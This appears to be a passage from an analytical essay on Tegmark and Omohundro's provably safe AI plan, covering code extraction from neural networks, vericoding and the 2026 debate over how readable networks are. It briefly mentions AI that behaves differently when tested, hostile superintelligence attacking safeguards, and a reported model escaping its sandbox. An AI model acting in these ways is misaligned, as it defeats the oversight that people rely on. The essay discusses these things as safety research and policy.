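In the journal version, Michaud and colleagues claim only that turning black boxes into code is "not entirely impossible". They list what is still missing: better handling of noisy networks, continuous numbers, transformers, much larger networks and automatic proofs. Lad's (2024) thesis, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Progress Towards Quantitative AI Safety*, which Tegmark supervised, presents the same results as a step towards more reliable AI.

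Part of MIPS, in its present form, tries every possible labelling of the clusters, which soon becomes impossible as memory grows. Two bits of memory give four clusters and 24 possible labellings, but three bits give 40,320 and four bits about 21 trillion.

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) later extended code extraction to transformers, with some loss of exactness. They designed a transformer for the purpose. Its attention units learn to copy single numbers from one place to another, and its arithmetic units usually take only two inputs each, which keeps the formula search manageable. The extracted programs handled continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, that MIPS could not. They matched MIPS's perfect scores on every shared task except binary addition. On that task they averaged 99 per cent, which rules out a proof of correctness.

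In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) showed that small transformers of a more ordinary design can be translated exactly into programs if a standard rescaling step can be simplified. The exact program for a four-layer network that found the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers reduced it to three lines by removing everything that made little difference.

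Huang and colleagues' method usually worked on networks that could handle longer inputs than those in training, and it failed on all the networks that could not. This suggests that code extraction works best when a network has learned a general rule. This is a drawback for safety, because people would especially want to check networks that rely on unreliable shortcuts. The researchers also counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network on 90 per cent of inputs, which is far below the standard for a guarantee. They think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, although parts of one might.

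Tegmark is more hopeful. He conjectured in a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, that the share of a network's knowledge that people can extract grows with its intelligence. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) provide a little evidence for this in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*. They had a language model write Python programs to imitate attention heads, the units that carry out a transformer's attention. The average overlap between a head's attention pattern and that of its best program rose from 69 per cent in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to 79 per cent in a model with three billion weights.

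The researchers then replaced some of the models' attention heads with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16 per cent. But many of the programs mainly attend to the first word, and in two of the models, deleting up to a third of the heads did about as little harm on question-answering tests as replacing them. The programs also determine only which words a head attends to. The rest of the model remains a neural network, so proving something about the programs would not prove it about the whole model.

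Tegmark returned to addition in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a helix and add them with a version of the Clock method. The two researchers confirmed this by altering the models' internal values and observing the effects. This explains how the models add, but it does not provide a program that could replace them or a proof that they always add correctly.

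Other researchers have tried to prove properties of the network itself, which avoids the gap between network and program. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. The better they understood a network's method, the shorter their proofs could be and the closer the proved minimum came to the real accuracy. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) introduced a way to prove that a simplified part of an image-recognition network agrees with the whole network across a continuous range of inputs. For larger networks, Gross and colleagues see a major obstacle in small errors that build up through the network. Because these errors follow no pattern, it is hard to keep the proof short.

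## How Tegmark used the work in public, and whether it supports his conclusions

Tegmark and Omohundro published their case for provably safe AI in September 2023 without a worked example of code extraction. Tegmark then told audiences that the plan could work, citing the adder, the program he and Liu had extracted from a trained network. He used that claim to argue for a law.

### The manifesto

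Tegmark and Omohundro assume that either a person misusing a powerful AI or the AI itself will attack the system. Companies use human feedback to make their models behave harmfully less often. That helps with ordinary users, but if one request in a million still gets a harmful answer, a capable attacker will look for that request. Tegmark and Omohundro want harm to be impossible and think only a proof can establish that.

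They support this with Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every statement that is true in all models of a theory has a proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if none of the states it can reach breaks a safety rule, someone could in principle prove that by listing them all. So if no proof exists, the machine can reach a state that breaks the rule, and a hostile superintelligence may well find it.

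The reasoning that a proof exists is sound, but it doesn't show that people can find one. Just 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so nobody will ever write out a proof that lists them all, and people may not be able to find a shorter one. A system could therefore be safe without anyone being able to prove it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, but answer that people would then have to rely on evidence, which a much cleverer adversary could fake.

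Much of the plan concerns hardware and doesn't involve reading neural networks. Chips would check a program's proof before running it and refuse to run any program without one, and DNA synthesisers and drones would have similar checks. The chips would also block unproven models that people download and run themselves, which company rules can't prevent. But someone would have to design such hardware, protect it from tampering and get every maker of powerful chips to adopt it.

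Producing a safe program involves discovering a method, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Neural networks already beat people at discovering methods in many fields. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to stay in charge of the specification. They answer the objection that nobody can specify "don't harm humans" by saying that many useful rules are easy to specify, such as that nobody gets into a computer without valid credentials. A proof that a computer meets this rule would be valuable because it would help stop thieves from stealing a powerful AI, but it would not limit what the AI does for its owners.

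The manifesto describes two routes to writing the code. In the first, which Tegmark has since called self-export, the AI writes out what it knows as a program, much as a physicist can turn a feel for how objects fall into a formula. Humans are the only species that does this well, so an AI might have to reach human level first, and Tegmark and Omohundro worried that this would be too late. Liu's research belongs to the second route, extraction, in which another AI with full access to the network works out the network's method from its weights.

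Yet the manifesto hardly draws on that research. Only one of its more than 90 references is a paper by Liu, *Precision Machine Learning*, written with Michaud and Tegmark in 2022. Tegmark and Omohundro cite it for the finding that neural networks do worse than older methods at low-dimensional interpolation, or filling in values between known data points when there are only a few variables. They use this to support a side point, that verified code might run more efficiently than the network it replaces. They cite no paper on grokking or modular training. They mention that language models can sometimes be split into modules, but their source is a conference at MIT, so the remark isn't evidence that they had Liu's method in mind.

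They did ask for something like the adder. One of their challenge problems is a benchmark in which researchers train a network on the results of a known algorithm, such as the sorting method Quicksort, and then try to recover the algorithm from the network. Five months later, Michaud and Liu's 62 tasks came close to such a benchmark.

### The adder on stage

Tegmark presented the adder to a general audience in *How to keep AI under control* (2023), a TED talk that came out as a podcast that December. According to the transcript on Kekenet, a Chinese site for people learning English, he introduced it right after saying that provably safe systems are "clearly not impossible". He did not name Liu when he showed it. He then said that provably safe AI would take time and work, that most of the benefits people want from AI don't require superintelligence, and that the world should therefore pause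 the race to superintelligence but not AI as a whole. The adder is some evidence that the technical plan is possible, but the case for a pause also depends heavily on the claim that people would lose little by waiting, and the adder is no evidence for that.

In his talk of 9 December 2023, Tegmark credited Liu by name. He also said that because the plan was "actually not impossible", it was easier to defend a policy that would make AGI illegal unless it had provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. He compared this to American drug law, which doesn't let a company sell a drug without figures for how many patients will have bad side effects.

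His argument seems to run like this:

1. A law should not demand something that nobody could ever supply.
2. The adder shows that people can turn what a network has learned into provably correct code.
3. A law may therefore demand proofs of safety from the makers of AGI.

The adder shows that code extraction can work for addition, but Tegmark's conclusion requires it to work for AGI. One example refutes the claim that extraction can never work on any network, though it is very weak evidence that extraction would work on a system that writes, plans and persuades. Nobody has a full specification for such a system, and there may be no compact method for doing what it does.

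The comparison with drugs doesn't fill the gap, because drug companies don't prove anything mathematically. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain reaction, statisticians can be about 95 per cent confident that the reaction affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. That is a quantitative bound, the weaker standard that Tegmark allowed for, but it holds only if future patients resemble the ones in the trial. An AI system will meet people who are trying to make it fail, and it may behave differently when it detects a test. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves had written that passing tests is necessary for safety but not sufficient. Neither the adder proof nor drug testing shows how to calculate a bound for AGI.

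Tegmark could also drop the first point. If AGI without a safety proof might kill everyone, governments have a reason to forbid it whether or not anyone can supply the proof, and a requirement that nobody can meet would work as a ban. He could make that argument without the adder, which gives at most a little hope that developers could one day satisfy the law. Someone who thinks the danger is small will oppose the law anyway, so the real disagreement is about the size of the danger, which the adder cannot settle. However, Tegmark said only that the result made his policy easier to defend.

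### Vericoding

By November 2025 Tegmark had shifted his emphasis to self-export. In his talk that month, he proposed that people not deploy their most powerful networks, but use them for learning and have them write what they learned as verified software. He said that if the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio invented a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, nobody would put Bengio aboard to steer it. They would ask him to write the code, and then they would verify it.

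In what Tegmark calls vericoding, a person writes a formal specification and AI writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it. He contrasts this with "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in plain English and gets code that may have bugs. In tests that Tegmark and his co-workers ran, AI succeeded on 82 per cent of vericoding tasks in Dafny, 44 per cent in Rust (a language for fast and reliable software) and 27 per cent in Lean (a language that mathematicians use for machine-checked proofs). On the easier task of proving that existing code meets its specification, the success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year.

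These percentages measure how often the method produces a program that passes the proof checker. The 73 per cent failure rate on Lean tasks does not mean that 73 per cent of the programs were dangerous, because the checker rejects failed attempts and nobody has to run them. The results are a year old, and current models probably do better. But every task in such a test comes with a formal specification, so even a perfect score would not show what to do about tasks for which nobody can write one.

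Tegmark's group is also trying to formally verify Signal, which he said would be the first messaging app to be verified this way. This is a much better test than addition because people depend on Signal, nobody could try every possible input, and the manifesto had listed privacy among the first things worth proving. Success would show that AI can help verify software in everyday use, but not that anyone can extract code from a neural network, since human programmers wrote Signal.

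The worry in 2023 was that self-export might need an AI so capable that it would come too late. In the 2025 talk, the link between capability and self-export became a reason for hope. If Tegmark's conjecture is right and more intelligent networks can export a larger share of what they know, a near-superintelligence would be very good at it. But to get that benefit, somebody has to build and run a near-superintelligent network without a proof that it is safe. A proof checker protects people from bad programs the network writes, but not from anything else it does in the meantime. The amount of knowledge that isn't exported can also grow even as the exported share rises. An AI that exports half of 10 units of knowledge leaves 5 unexplained, while one that exports 70 per cent of 100 leaves 30.

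Tegmark (2026) again made self-export the goal in *Neural network interpretability*, a lecture he gave in September 2026. The abstract calls it "the ultimate interpretability challenge". The lecture began with a survey of how symmetry and geometric structure emerge in networks because they help the networks generalise to new examples. This resembles Liu's finding about grokking that evenly spaced points allowed a network to answer sums it had never seen. The abstract names no papers, so the connection is only plausible. Tegmark did not mention grokking, modular training or KANs in the talks of December 2023 and November 2025.

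Liu's line of work seems to matter less to the plan than it did in 2023, though this is an inference and Tegmark has not said so. If an AI can write the program and the proof, nobody has to read the AI's weights, and the program need not even use the AI's own method. There is still a reason to look inside the AI, because anyone who wants more programs has to keep running it, and a specification covers only what the finished program must do.

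### Whether anyone can understand a large network

Extraction depends on people or other AI systems understanding large networks. In autumn 2026, interpretability researchers argued in public about how close they were to such an understanding. The dispute began on 15 October with an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally.

Many researchers had believed that a network short of units packs unrelated ideas into the same ones, which they call superposition. Their most famous example was a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata writes that he helped spread this view and now thinks it was mostly a mistake. The early image network that researchers studied had almost no easily interpretable units in its last layer. When he retrained it with ordinary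 design improvements that engineers have made since, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of those units became easy to interpret.

He then studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A unit's signal can be positive or negative, and he counted the two directions separately. He estimated that about 90 per cent of these directions had one main function and another 7 per cent had two related functions. He could not yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. Some apparent mixtures of functions had developed from a single idea. For example, one unit that detected the sequence "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

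Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job and how weak a signal one includes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose team discovered the Clock method for addition, thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Other work from November supports part of Cammarata's claim. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates each unit and what it adds to a model's output. They found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, but those units generally represented ideas related to the fact.

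Model size is a harder problem. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that only a few units matter for any one prediction. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) checked this on 23 open models by counting how many units each one needed to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so tracing a single prediction through the largest model would mean following far more units. It is also uncertain how much of this applies to the leading companies' own models. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that their designs are not public, but expects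 at least some of the results to carry over.

If Cammarata is right, he has made diagnosis much easier. Someone who suspects that a risk-scoring network counts past convictions the wrong way could search the descriptions for the unit responsible. His work helps less with a guarantee, which would also have to cover the units he can't yet explain, at least 20,000 in every million. Even a correct description of every unit would not be a program, because a description such as "responds to Colorado" doesn't specify exactly what the unit computes or how thousands of units combine.

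His findings could make Liu's modular training less necessary, since there is little point in training special networks to be readable if ordinary ones already are. But the experiment with the image network supports the idea behind modular training, that building a network differently can make it far easier to read.

### An FDA for AI

Tegmark has continued to compare AI with drugs. In September 2026 he told Fox News Digital that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. The interview followed a private Senate briefing. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) had listed Tegmark as a speaker alongside Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

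At a panel discussion summarised in Digital Watch's *Town Hall*, Tegmark argued for binding safety standards and clinical trials before companies deploy AI. The manifesto had already proposed standards, but there Tegmark and Omohundro wanted chips to enforce them by checking proofs. Trials produce statistics, so a regulator could start with them before anyone has a proof about a large AI system, and ask for proofs later where developers can supply them. This makes the proposal more practical and less dependent on the adder, but it gives up the certainty that attracted Tegmark to proof.

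Some of Tegmark's opponents accept a good deal of this. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who debated him in a video for the New York Post, wrote afterwards in *Etzioni on AI* (2026) that neither man trusts AI companies to regulate themselves and that both would limit an AI system's access to what its work requires. They disagreed about whether a rogue AI or human error explained an incident that summer in which an OpenAI model broke out of its sandbox, a closed testing environment. If human error was the cause, a proof about the model would not have prevented the escape unless the proof also covered how people had set up the sandbox.

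Tegmark and Omohundro had listed the rule about access in 2023 as a candidate for a formal specification. It is far easier to write down than a rule against harming people, because an engineer can list the files and connections a program may use. The ordinary software around a network can enforce the list, so engineers could prove that the rule holds without understanding the network or extracting code from it.
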